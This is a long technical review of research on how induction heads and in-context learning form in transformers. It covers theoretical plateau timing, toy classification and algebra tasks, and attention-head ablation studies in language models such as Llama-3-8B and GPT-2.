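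The proof doesn't establish which of the 19 numbers will grow. In experiments, three became large: those for attention from a label to its exemplar, matching, and output of the retrieved label. Together they make up an induction head, and they correspond to Reddy's p, m and r.

### Why the delay grows with the square of the context

Muşat and colleagues then allowed only these three numbers to change and proved that they always form in the order r, m, p. The time r takes to pass one half grows in proportion to N. The times for m and p grow in proportion to N². The theorem needs further assumptions: training in infinitely small steps, input vectors that are all perpendicular and of length one, and a query that always matches the last exemplar in the context. For long contexts, the paper's gradient equations give these approximate times:

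| Parameter | Time to pass one half | With 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Readout, r | 0.7 N | 70 |
| Match, m | 1.0 N² | 9,600 |
| Previous-token attention, p | 1.7 N² | 17,000 |

The readout has a signal from the beginning because untrained attention averages all the context tokens. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of that average, so the gradient for r is proportional to 1/N.

The learning signal for matching is weak at first because both untrained layers average over the context. The first layer's averaging leaves only about one part in 2N of the exemplar in the correct label's buffer. The second layer spreads its attention over all 2N tokens, so slightly raising one token's score hardly changes the output. Each layer contributes a factor of 1/N, so the gradient for m is proportional to 1/N².

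Previous-token attention can't grow much until matching does. While attention is still nearly even, p grows at m times the rate of m, so it barely changes at first, grows as fast as m when m reaches 1, and grows faster than m after that.

One half is a low threshold for counting a part as formed. At p = 0.5 and N = 100, a label still places less than 1 percent of its attention on its exemplar, and the loss has hardly changed. In the same equations, the loss actually drops at about 2.5 N², so the square law still holds. The low threshold also explains why the order in the theorem is hard to see in a real network, where Reddy found that the two attention patterns appeared together. The underlying scores can form one after the other, but the patterns stay nearly uniform until both scores are large.

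### Three ways to divide the circuit

Reddy, Singh and Muşat all arrive at three parts by different methods. Reddy chose three parameters that imitate the circuit, Singh and colleagues separated subcircuits by clamping, and Muşat and colleagues combined a symmetry proof with observation. The table lists the symbols each paper uses.

| Part | Reddy | Singh and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
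| Previous-token attention, p | β₁ | First layer, including copying the exemplar forward | α |
| Match, m | α | Matching, including where to read the query and key vectors | β |
| Readout, r | ξ | Copying, including where to read the value vector | γ |

The main difference, shown in the first row, is that the first layer in the two mathematical models only has to learn where to attend, because exemplar storage is built in. Storage seems to matter, since clamping attention perfectly to the previous token barely sped up learning by itself.

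In Muşat and colleagues' equations, perfect previous-token attention would remove one of the two factors of 1/N and so shorten the delay from order N² to order N. The clamping result doesn't refute this, because it comes from sequences with only two pairs. With so few pairs, by Reddy's approximation, a label gives a third of its attention to its exemplar even before training, so there is little dilution to remove. Repeating the clamp with 50 or 100 pairs would be a much better test.

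The models also don't match the clamping experiments on the effect of the number of labels. By Reddy's formula, going from five possible labels to 15, with two pairs in the context, raises the initial gradient of the readout from 0.12 to 0.17, so more labels should help the readout start learning. But Singh and colleagues found that more labels made copying slower to learn. The likely reason is that Reddy's r stands for all labels at once, while a real network has to learn a separate vector for each label and gets fewer examples of each when there are more labels. Muşat's loss has no list of labels, so it predicts no effect. Neither model includes the number of exemplar classes, though increasing it slowed matching in the clamping experiments.

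### Does the network have to guess first?

In both mathematical models, the output side develops first, but a network can learn to match without guessing beforehand. When Singh and colleagues supplied copying from the start of training, the network had no other labels to rule out, yet it still learned to match, and sooner than usual.

Muşat's network also does not choose from a list of labels. Early in training, it outputs the average of the context, which lowers the loss only from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), or about 0.94 with eight pairs. This drop would be easy to miss on a training curve, but it is enough to give the readout the right sign and a usable size.

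So the circuit seems to need a working readout, which the network usually develops by learning to guess among the labels in the context. When L equals N, this guessing gives no advantage, so nothing pushes the readout to grow in the right direction. The network doesn't have to fully learn to guess this way first. In Reddy's equations, the loss starts to fall steeply while the network still gives most of its probability to labels that aren't in the context.

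### How repetition shortens the plateau

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how long a network takes to learn to attend to one token among many. The task is simpler than exemplar-label classification. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of length d, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last one. The model has a readout matrix and one attention score for each position, and these scores don't depend on the tokens' contents.

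The readout again learns first, from the small share of the average that the relevant token contributes. Attention can then improve, which gives the readout a clearer signal. The time needed to leave the plateau is roughly proportional to

T × √d

multiplied by a slowly growing logarithm. This model has a single attention pattern to learn, and the delay grows with the first power of the sequence length.

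Zucchet and colleagues then trained full transformers on associative recall, which is close to the exemplar-label task. The network sees pairs of tokens and has to return the partner of a repeated token. The number of training steps needed to reach 5 percent accuracy grew as the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs required almost five times as many steps. They suggest that the exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn together and each adds to it. Muşat's two factors of 1/N give a mechanism for this, and the predicted exponent of 2 is close to the measured 2.25.

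Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token occurs B times in the context, untrained attention already gives it B times as much weight, and the delay becomes proportional to T/B. This offers an explanation for the earlier finding that burstiness promotes in-context learning.

Repetition across sequences also helps. Suppose the relevant token is the same special vector in a fraction q of all sequences. The delay is then divided by

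√(q²d + (1 − q)²)

With d = 64 and q = 0.5, this comes to about 4. The readout quickly learns what to do with the special vector, which moves attention to the right position, and this helps with every other vector too. The advantage is temporary, since the readout takes longer to finish learning the vectors that appear less often.

In associative recall, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast, measured on test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, the network learned shortcuts. For example, when the answer occurs several times in the context, the network can get it right by choosing the most frequent value, without any matching.

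### Memorizing takes away the signal

In 2026, Musat and colleagues extended the symmetry argument to a wider class of tasks in which the input is a list of short blocks of tokens. These tasks include associative recall, longer repeated phrases and chains of several lookups. They proved that if a network's weights start in a low-dimensional set, training keeps them there. For a network with two attention layers and one head in each, the set has 28 dimensions. These include the same three numbers that form an induction head, and a fourth that lets the network recall memorized pairings directly from the query.

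They used this to calculate how memorizing affects copying. Let f be the fraction of queries with rare tokens that the network can't memorize, and v the fraction of common queries where the answer in the context differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual pairings, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of about

f + (1 − f)v

If both fractions are 10 percent, the circuit receives only 19 percent of its former gradient. The formula accounts for two of the effects that Chan and colleagues found in 2022, because rare classes increase f and multiple labels per class increase v. According to a second theorem, on burstiness, repeating the relevant block b times multiplies the gradient by b when irrelevant blocks greatly outnumber relevant ones.

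The theory explains less about why copying fades. In the theory, memorizing comes first and slows copying, but in the experiments on fading, memorizing replaced copying that had already been learned. The difference probably comes from the symmetry assumption, which lets one number store every pairing at once. A network that sees 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each has to learn far more than one number. The memory circuit in the theorem also bypasses the attention layers, so it can't support copying through a shared second layer, as the memory-based strategy did in the 2025 experiments.

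### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied previous-token attention alone, using a network with one attention layer that must output the previous token at every position. They asked which attention pattern is most probable for a given number of training sequences and a preference for small weights. Their transition therefore happens as the amount of data increases, not as training goes on.

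Two numbers describe the head's attention pattern, one for how evenly it attends to the whole sequence and one for how strongly it attends to the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, the even pattern and the copying pattern are separate solutions, and the copying pattern is better only when data is plentiful. In the paper's main example, the best solution switched from the even pattern to the copying pattern at about 300 sequences, and the loss dropped abruptly. Physicists call a jump like this a first-order phase transition, as when water boils.

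With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the best solution ignored the context when there was very little data. As the data increased, uniform attention grew continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. The previous-token pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and sharpened gradually, becoming clear by 800. Softmax attention skips the early stage because its weights always add up to one, so an untrained head already attends uniformly.

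Linear attention also needs more data than softmax attention. For sequences of length T and a vocabulary of V tokens, the data needed for copying grows roughly as T(log T)² with softmax attention and as T^1.5 × √V with linear attention. Networks trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, closely matched these predictions. For linear attention, though, Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that had reached the best solution.

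They conclude that softmax attention shows no sign of copying before it appears, but this applies to a comparison of networks trained on different amounts of data. Within a single training run, the scores in Muşat's equations grow steadily long before the loss falls, and a researcher who knew which weights to examine could follow them. The task also provides the previous-token head with a correct answer at every position. In an induction circuit, the same head gets a useful signal only through the second layer. The theory therefore leaves out this dependence on the second layer, which was identified by clamping as a cause of the delay.

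### The assumptions against ordinary training

**Zero starting weights.** Real networks start from small random weights. Muşat and colleagues trained a more standard two-layer transformer from a random start, using a version of Adam and the usual probability-based loss. The trained weights had the predicted structure plus some noise. In the 2026 paper, Musat and colleagues also saw weights move toward the low-dimensional set during training, but they proved only that weights already in the set stay there.

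Models that start from zero weights also can't show competition between heads, because heads in a layer that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical. Theories with one head per layer therefore can't explain why one of the eight heads in Singh and colleagues' network formed first. When Musat and colleagues varied the starting weights of a three-layer network, a circuit sometimes won because a large starting weight strengthened one of its rivals, which then held back another rival.

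Muşat's timing theorem assumes that all input vectors are perpendicular, which requires each vector to have at least as many numbers as there are exemplars and labels in the sequence. The standard transformer in the same paper easily met this requirement, with vectors of 2,048 numbers for 32 tokens and 32 positions. The network in the clamping experiments had vectors of only 64 numbers for 50 characters, five labels and the position information. When all the vectors are perpendicular, no two exemplars resemble each other and the number of classes can't affect the loss, so the theorem doesn't explain why matching is slower with more characters.

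Assuming that the query always matches the last pair makes the algebra easier, but it probably also picks the slowest case. An untrained first layer averages all earlier tokens, which means averaging 2N − 1 tokens at the last label but only one at the first. Matching should therefore get a clearer early signal when the query can refer to any pair. The researchers' check of the N² law kept the query on the last pair and met the theorem's other assumptions, so it is more a test of the algebra than of ordinary training.

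Averaging gradients over all possible data rules out memorizing particular training sequences. It also removes the random variation between batches, which could push a network off a saddle. Zucchet and colleagues' theory predicts how fast the training loss falls, not how well the network does on other data, so it doesn't cover the shortcuts they saw with heavy repetition.

**Merged weights.** An attention head normally has separate query and key matrices, and its scores depend on their product. Both of Muşat's theories treat this product as one matrix. Lavie and colleagues do the same, and show that for very wide networks this doesn't change which attention patterns are probable in advance. But it can change the speed of learning. When two small matrices are multiplied together, each slows the other's learning, as with the numbers in the product model, so the merged version probably predicts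 too short a plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues compared optimizers on their single-token task, using a transformer with one layer and one head. The plateau's length grew as sequence length to the power 1.07 under plain gradient descent and 0.57 under Adam, and Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions. This complicates the agreement between the N² law and the measured exponent of 2.25, because the law is for plain gradient descent and the measurement comes from networks trained with Adam. With two layers and four heads, the exponent under Adam was 0.80. If each attention layer in associative recall contributed between 0.57 and 0.80, the total would be at most 1.6, below the measured 2.25. Either learning two patterns together takes longer than the sum of learning each alone, or associative recall is harder in some way the simpler task doesn't capture.

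## Toy tasks altered to test how far copying carries

Most results so far come from tasks that a network can solve by copying a label. Researchers have tested the limits of the copying circuit by running the network on data it wasn't trained on, and by changing the task so that the context no longer contains the answer.

### From random vectors to handwritten characters

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that involves only matching and copying. The context is a list of vectors whose entries are drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The query is a noisy version of one of these vectors, the match, whose position changes from sequence to sequence. The network has to output the vector right after the match, multiplied by a fixed matrix. Every sequence has new vectors, so the network can't memorize pairings and can identify the match only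 by its resemblance to the query.

Small transformers learned this task in the familiar way, with the loss staying on a plateau and then dropping while attention to the previous token and to the token after the match rose. Gonon and colleagues saw this in networks with two to 32 layers, but a one-layer network never solved the task. Four kinds of network without attention also failed to solve it. After ten times as much training as the transformers, the best of them still had about five times the unavoidable error.

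The researchers then took a two-layer transformer trained only on random vectors and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They gave it new input and output layers for Singh and colleagues' five-token Omniglot task and trained only those, using 50 characters. On 100 new characters, this network reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the computation the same network needed when trained from scratch. It also reached 99 percent, which the network trained from scratch did not reach within 4,000 steps. The training settings had been tuned for training from scratch, so they did not favor the transferred network.

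The frozen layers had never received a label and had learned only to find a vector that resembles the query and copy the one after it. Their success on Omniglot suggests that the task requires nothing else when the query is an exact copy of one exemplar, and Gonon and colleagues call this version a match-and-copy task. The frozen network might also cope with varied drawings, since each number in its training queries had a correlation of only about 0.83 with the corresponding number in the match, but the researchers did not test this.

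The experiment lacks an important control, a network with frozen random layers. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the input and output layers of two-layer transformers and left the other weights at their random starting values. In one task, the network received a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then had to give the value of one marker. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the random networks were always right, and their attention looked like that of an induction circuit. With vectors of 16 numbers, they were right 7.5 percent of the time, but fully trained networks of that size were right only 12 percent of the time.

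A wide random network apparently contains attention patterns varied enough that the input layer can learn to use one. The network in the transfer experiment had vectors of 128 numbers, between these two sizes, so it isn't clear how well random layers would have done. Bhattamishra and colleagues included a comparison with random layers when they froze GPT-2, but the transfer experiment had no such control. Its speed advantage on Omniglot is good evidence that the frozen layers were useful, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the circuit they had learned.

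### Taking the answer out of the context

Transfer between two copying tasks cannot show what happens when copying fails, so Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, changed the exemplar-label task so that the network has to work out which set of labels applies. Before training, they fixed three mappings that label the same items differently. All the pairs in a sequence come from one mapping, and the network has to give the query's label under that mapping. Here is a small example with four items.

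| Item | Mapping 1 | Mapping 2 | Mapping 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the input is "A 1 B 3 C", the pairs come from mapping 2, so the answer is 0. Neither C nor 0 appears earlier in the input, so an induction circuit has nothing to match and nothing useful to copy. The task fails the first condition for reduction to copying, that the context contains an exemplar of the query's class.

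The experiment had 64 classes of items, 32 labels and four item-label pairs in each context. The network was much like Reddy's, with two attention layers of one head each and a small classifier. Its accuracy rose in three steps, and its attention changed at each step.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
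| Query and labels | About 75% | Query attends to the context labels | Query attends to itself |
| Whole pairs | 100% | Each label attends to its exemplar | Query attends to the context labels |

In the first phase, the network has memorized the three labels that each item can have and guesses among them, which in the example means 2, 0 and 3. In the second phase, it also uses the labels in the context, but not which item each one belongs to. In the example, it could rule out 3 because that label already belongs to another item. In the third phase, it uses the pairing of A with 1, which occurs only in mapping 2.

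The first layer of the final circuit does the same job as a previous-token head. Unlike an induction head, the second layer collects information from the pairs in general, because no exemplar matches the query. The classifier combines this information with the query to produce a label it has stored.

When Minegishi and colleagues used only one mapping and always put the query's item in the context, accuracy rose in a single jump, as in Reddy's experiments, instead of in three steps. The attention maps showed an induction circuit. Accuracy alone would not reveal whether the network had used this circuit or memorized the single fixed mapping.

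The researchers also restricted networks to the attention patterns of one phase from the start of training. Accuracy stopped at that phase's level when they used the patterns of the first or second phase, and went to 100 percent in one jump when they used those of the third. This is stronger evidence than attention and accuracy changing at the same time, because it shows that each phase's patterns are enough to produce that phase's accuracy.

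Networks can form the third circuit without first forming the other two. They skipped both when members of the same class varied a lot, which makes memorizing harder. They learned in only one phase when the context had 16 or more pairs. With up to 18 mappings, accuracy still rose in sudden jumps, but it started lower and the next jump came later.

### What labels reveal without their exemplars

The middle circuit is surprising because it does not use the pairing that defines the task. Minegishi and colleagues used a simpler case with two mappings to explain how it can still help. There are K items and K labels, each mapping uses every label exactly once, and no item has the same label in both. The context contains four different items, none of them the query.

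Suppose the first mapping is in force, and the query's label is 5 under the first mapping and 9 under the second. The label 5 can't be in the context, because it belongs to the query. If 9 is in the context, it belongs to another item and so can't be the answer, which leaves 5. Exactly one of the other K − 1 items has the label 9 under the first mapping, and the context contains four of those items. The wrong option therefore appears with probability

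p = 4/(K − 1)

The network is then certain of the answer. Otherwise it has to guess between two labels, so its overall accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

| Items, K | Chance of ruling out the wrong label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 79% |
| 16 | 27% | 63% |
| 32 | 13% | 56% |

Networks restricted to the middle circuit nearly matched these values. As K grows, the accuracy approaches 50 percent, so the circuit does little better than guessing from the query alone.

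This calculation can't explain the plateau at 75 percent in the main experiment, because 64 items share 32 labels there and a label in the context may also belong to the query. The plateau probably arises because the mappings use the labels unequally. If each mapping gives every item a random label, about 13 percent of the labels will be missing from any one mapping, and others will belong to four or five items. Seeing a label in the context rules out any mapping that lacks it and makes mappings that use it often more likely. On the assumption of random labels, the best possible accuracy from the query and four unpaired labels is roughly calculated at a little under 80 percent, close to the observed plateau.

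The same reasoning fits the results when Minegishi and colleagues changed the number of items. With 128 or 256 items, label frequencies differ less from one mapping to another, and the network went straight from the first phase to the third. With 32 items, the frequencies differ more, and the network tended to start with the second phase.

### Why shuffled labels do little harm

A circuit that ignores the pairing should give the same answer if the labels in the context change places. "A 3 B 1 C" contains the same labels as "A 1 B 3 C", so the two inputs are equivalent to the middle circuit. An induction circuit would fail whenever the swap put the wrong label next to the matching exemplar. Throughout training, Minegishi and colleagues tested their network on sequences with shuffled labels, and its accuracy on them rose as the middle circuit formed.

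Minegishi and colleagues say that circuits like the middle one may explain a puzzling result from 2022, when Sewon Min and colleagues found that language models do only slightly worse on few-shot tasks if the examples carry random labels. This is plausible, because labels such as "positive" and "negative" suggest a sentiment task even when attached to the wrong reviews.

Shuffling the labels in the toy task is a milder test than replacing them at random, though, because it preserves the set of labels in the context, which is all the middle circuit uses. Drawing replacements from all 32 labels would have removed most of that information. The difference matters less in a task with only two labels, where random replacement usually leaves both in the prompt. The toy result offers a mechanism that could explain the behavior of language models, but Minegishi and colleagues did not look for it in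 a language model by removing heads or changing activations.

### Smooth curves with changes underneath

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in three steps. One head kept the query-only pattern in both layers until the end of training, while the other developed the pattern that uses whole pairs. Around training step 30,000, the second head passed through the pattern of the middle circuit, with no visible effect on the accuracy curve. With four heads, two ended up with the query-only pattern and two with the whole-pair pattern.

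In Singh and colleagues' copying network, by contrast, the second-layer heads largely duplicated one another. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that several heads let a network explore different circuits in parallel. If so, a smooth loss curve in a language model doesn't rule out sudden changes inside it. However, Minegishi and colleagues inferred the heads' roles from attention patterns and did not switch off heads to see what each one contributed.

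Networks with four or five attention layers also had smoother curves, with no separate phases, but the final circuit still formed in their first two layers. It also formed in a standard transformer with feed-forward layers, and in networks that had to predict every label in the sequence. Those last networks couldn't reach perfect accuracy because the early labels have little or no context to reveal the mapping.

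### The check on GPT-2 XL

To see whether their toy network's final circuit exists in a language model, Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, 872 short movie reviews to classify. Each prompt contained two reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative" and a third without a label. They measured how much each label attended to the review before it and how much the end of the prompt attended to the labels, averaging over all the heads in each layer. Attention from labels to their reviews peaked in the earlier layers, and attention to the labels was higher in the middle and later layers, which is the same order as in the toy network.

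This is weak evidence for the same mechanism. The researchers compared attention patterns but did not intervene on the model, so they could not show that its answers depended on those patterns. An ordinary induction circuit would also produce this order, since it too moves information about each exemplar to its label before a later head reads the labels. The measure of attention to labels averages over both labels, so it cannot distinguish a head that picks the matching label from one that collects information from both. The task also weakens the evidence, because when the two examples have different labels, one of those labels is the right answer and a model can copy it.

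Interventions on a similar task point to copying. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. When they replaced an example sentence with one of the opposite class but kept its label, the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one fell by 2.87 nats. They then restored the original prompt and inserted the labels' key vectors from the changed prompt in nine of the upper layers. This alone produced a drop of 2.35 nats. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

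The labels in these models therefore carry the class of the sentence before them, and later heads use it to find and copy the label that fits the query. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match by class. The circuit is much larger than the toy one, with about 20 heads that write the class and about 90 that read it. Copying can extend to sentences that share no words, as long as the model can recognize their class and the prompt contains the right label. GPT-2 XL may classify reviews the same way. If so, unlike Minegishi's toy network, it would not need to infer a task.

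### Inferring one of three memorized mappings

The toy network goes beyond copying, because it produces labels that are not in its input, but its inference is a narrow form of abstraction. It can succeed by recognizing familiar item-label pairs and retrieving a stored answer. The three mappings of 64 items contain only 192 pairs, and training covers all of them. One pair is usually enough to identify the mapping. With random labels, the chance that neither of the other two mappings gives the item the same label is (31/32)², or about 94 percent.

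The network could not learn a fourth mapping from the context, and neither could any other, because the labels are random and the pairs in the context contain no information about the label of an item that isn't among them. Similarly, to name the capital of Egypt, a language model must already have stored "Cairo", and the examples only indicate which fact about Egypt to give. But a language model has to choose among far more than three relations, and some few-shot tasks, such as taking the first word of a list, follow a rule that also works for new words. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits like theirs may produce the compact task representations that function-vector heads carry in language models, but they did not test this.

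The Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues show how recognizing a stored task differs from learning a new one. In the networks that memorized their chains, the second attention layer combined information about pairs of neighboring states into a summary of the chain, and the next feed-forward layer used that summary to retrieve the stored transition probabilities. This method needed less context than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it failed on chains outside the training set. The networks trained on many chains used an induction circuit, which is related to copying. It also worked on new chains, so it generalized better than the memory-based method in this task.

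*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider form of abstraction with a task based on groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence randomly assigns the elements of one or more small groups to 16 symbols and lists equations such as "dc = c". The network has to complete the next equation. Because a symbol's meaning changes from one sequence to the next, the network can't rely on a stored mapping and has to work out the meaning from the equations.

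Todd and colleagues made copying impossible by leaving both the queried equation and its reverse out of the context. A four-layer transformer still answered almost perfectly on eight-element groups not seen in training. It had learned rules that hold in every group. For instance, the equation "dc = c" shows that d leaves other elements unchanged, so "dp" must equal p. Another rule works by elimination. Combining p with two different elements never gives the same result, so each equation that begins with p rules out one possible answer to a new one that also begins with p. When copying was impossible, the first rule could solve about 29 percent of the test questions, and elimination could solve a further 39 percent.

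They confirmed several of these mechanisms by intervening on the network. One head did most of the copying, and inserting its output into a sequence with no equation to copy raised the probability of the copied symbol by 0.91 on average. To test elimination, they swapped parts of the last attention layer's output between sequences, which changed the symbols that the network kept as candidates or excluded, as expected.

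During training, the network learned to copy before it became good at either rule, and it then improved at both rules together. Todd and colleagues suggest that the rules build on copying. The order fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because copying from an identical or reversed equation solves about 80 percent of the training questions, which could by itself explain why the network learned copying first.

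## Disabling attention heads in trained language models

An induction circuit is enough to solve the toy task. A large language model also has hundreds or thousands of other attention heads, and its few-shot accuracy may depend mainly on those. Researchers can test this by disabling particular heads in a trained model and checking how many few-shot questions it still answers correctly. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, concluded from such tests that induction heads are fundamental to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) concluded that function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task, matter much more than induction heads.

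### Scoring heads and disabling them

Researchers find induction heads using the test on repeated random tokens described earlier. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current one last time, measured during the repeat. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3 percent of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. The score measures only attention, not whether the head copies what it attends to or whether a previous-token head supports it, and they describe it as a proxy.

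The function-vector score, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures a head's effect on the answer. For the task of giving a word's opposite, for example, researchers run the model on many prompts with correct examples, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and average the head's output. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" goes with "small" and the examples no longer show the task. They replace the head's output on this shuffled prompt with the average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Averaging over many prompts largely removes information about individual words, leaving mostly information about the task.

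Yin and Steinhardt also summed the average outputs of the 2 percent of heads with the highest function-vector scores and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) applies the same idea to a single prompt, summing the heads' outputs on that prompt instead of their averages over many.

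The comparison between the two scores is uneven. The induction score measures a head's attention on meaningless text, while the function-vector score measures its effect on few-shot answers and so favors heads that matter for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another. This prevents a head from looking important only because it helps with one particular task, but the function-vector score still favors heads that help with few-shot tasks in general.

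Both pairs of researchers disabled heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a collection of other inputs. Setting the output to zero is simpler but can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Because removing any part of a model may harm its performance somewhat, both pairs also disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

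### Removing induction heads from two larger models

Crosbie and Shutova studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, the latter of which has 2,304 heads. They removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest induction scores. For comparison, they removed random heads from the same layers.

Some of the tasks used meaningless patterns. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "P L P L", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The examples for this task excluded near-copies of the query, so "mango monkey" could not appear before the query "mango shark". The model therefore had to match words by category.

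They also used seven ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a movie review is positive. They tried these tasks with meaningful labels and also with the labels "Foo" and "Bar". The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50.

| Task and labels | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
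| Repeated letters, Foo/Bar | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 |
| Word categories, Foo/Bar | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Movie reviews, Positive/Negative | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| Movie reviews, Foo/Bar | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| Opinion or fact, Yes/No | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Opinion or fact, Foo/Bar | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 |

Removing only about ten heads caused the drop of almost 32 percentage points on repeated letters. With 3 percent removed, accuracy fell to 51.5 percent on that task and to 69.4 percent on word categories. InternLM2-20B lost less on repeated letters, falling from 88.1 to 73.4 percent with 1 percent of heads removed, but removing random heads again lowered accuracy much less.

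For the ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, Crosbie and Shutova reported what share of the benefit from ten examples was lost when they removed induction heads. This measure can exaggerate small changes. The loss was 113 percent on movie reviews, but the examples had raised the intact model's accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 92.4 to 94.6. The 64 percent loss on the opinion task is much better evidence because the examples had added 22 points there. In hate speech detection, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did no more harm than removing random heads.

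The results with "Foo" and "Bar" are easier to interpret because a model can guess from its training that a glowing review is "Positive", but can learn that it is "Foo" only from the examples. Accuracy on movie reviews fell about ten times as much with the arbitrary labels as with the meaningful ones. InternLM2-20B was an exception, losing less than one point on movie reviews, but its accuracy on a logical inference test with arbitrary labels fell from 80.1 to 61.7 percent.

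### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head stops everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the induction pattern. On the tasks with meaningless patterns, they stopped the chosen heads from attending to any token that had directly followed a token like the current one. On repeated letters, this lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3 percent, close to the 59.7 percent the model reached with the heads removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did.

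Every label in these prompts follows a colon, and the prompt also ends in a colon, so the block stops the heads from attending to any label, right or wrong, at the position where the model answers. The test therefore shows that these heads need to read labels, but not that they pick out the label of the example that matches the query. Minegishi and colleagues' toy network also reads the labels in its context, without finding a matching item.

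### Sparing the function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They defined each group as the top 2 percent of heads on the corresponding score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and shared 5 to 15 percent in the others. Still, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

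Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads and measured few-shot accuracy on the 19 test tasks. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, and removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. Because the induction and function-vector scores are related, some of the loss from removing induction heads might come from heads that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment but spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

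In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap between induction and function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either type had a similar effect.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads.

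Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found a reason for this split in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, where they measured the loss at every position in long texts. In an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions after the early ones. Removing induction heads did more harm further into the text, where there were more phrases to copy. If removing a group of heads raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both token 50 and token 500, predictions get worse at both positions, but the difference between the two losses stays the same. Function-vector heads can therefore matter a great deal for predicting text without affecting the token-loss difference. In this model, they remained more important than induction heads even late in the text.

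### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt list three reasons why their conclusions differ from earlier ones: the measure of in-context learning, the overlap between head types, and model size. They consider the measure most important. This makes sense for Olsson and colleagues, who relied mainly on the token-loss difference, but less sense for Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy on few-shot tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

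Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less in larger models, and Crosbie and Shutova's models were larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. But the models differ in other ways. For example, Llama-3-8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as the largest Pythia model.

The overlap between head types and the choice of tasks could still explain the difference in results. Crosbie and Shutova did not calculate function-vector scores, so the heads they removed may have included some that carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's results are compatible with theirs when no heads are exempt from removal. When the heads that rank high on both scores are exempt, the results don't show which of those heads' two functions the model was using.

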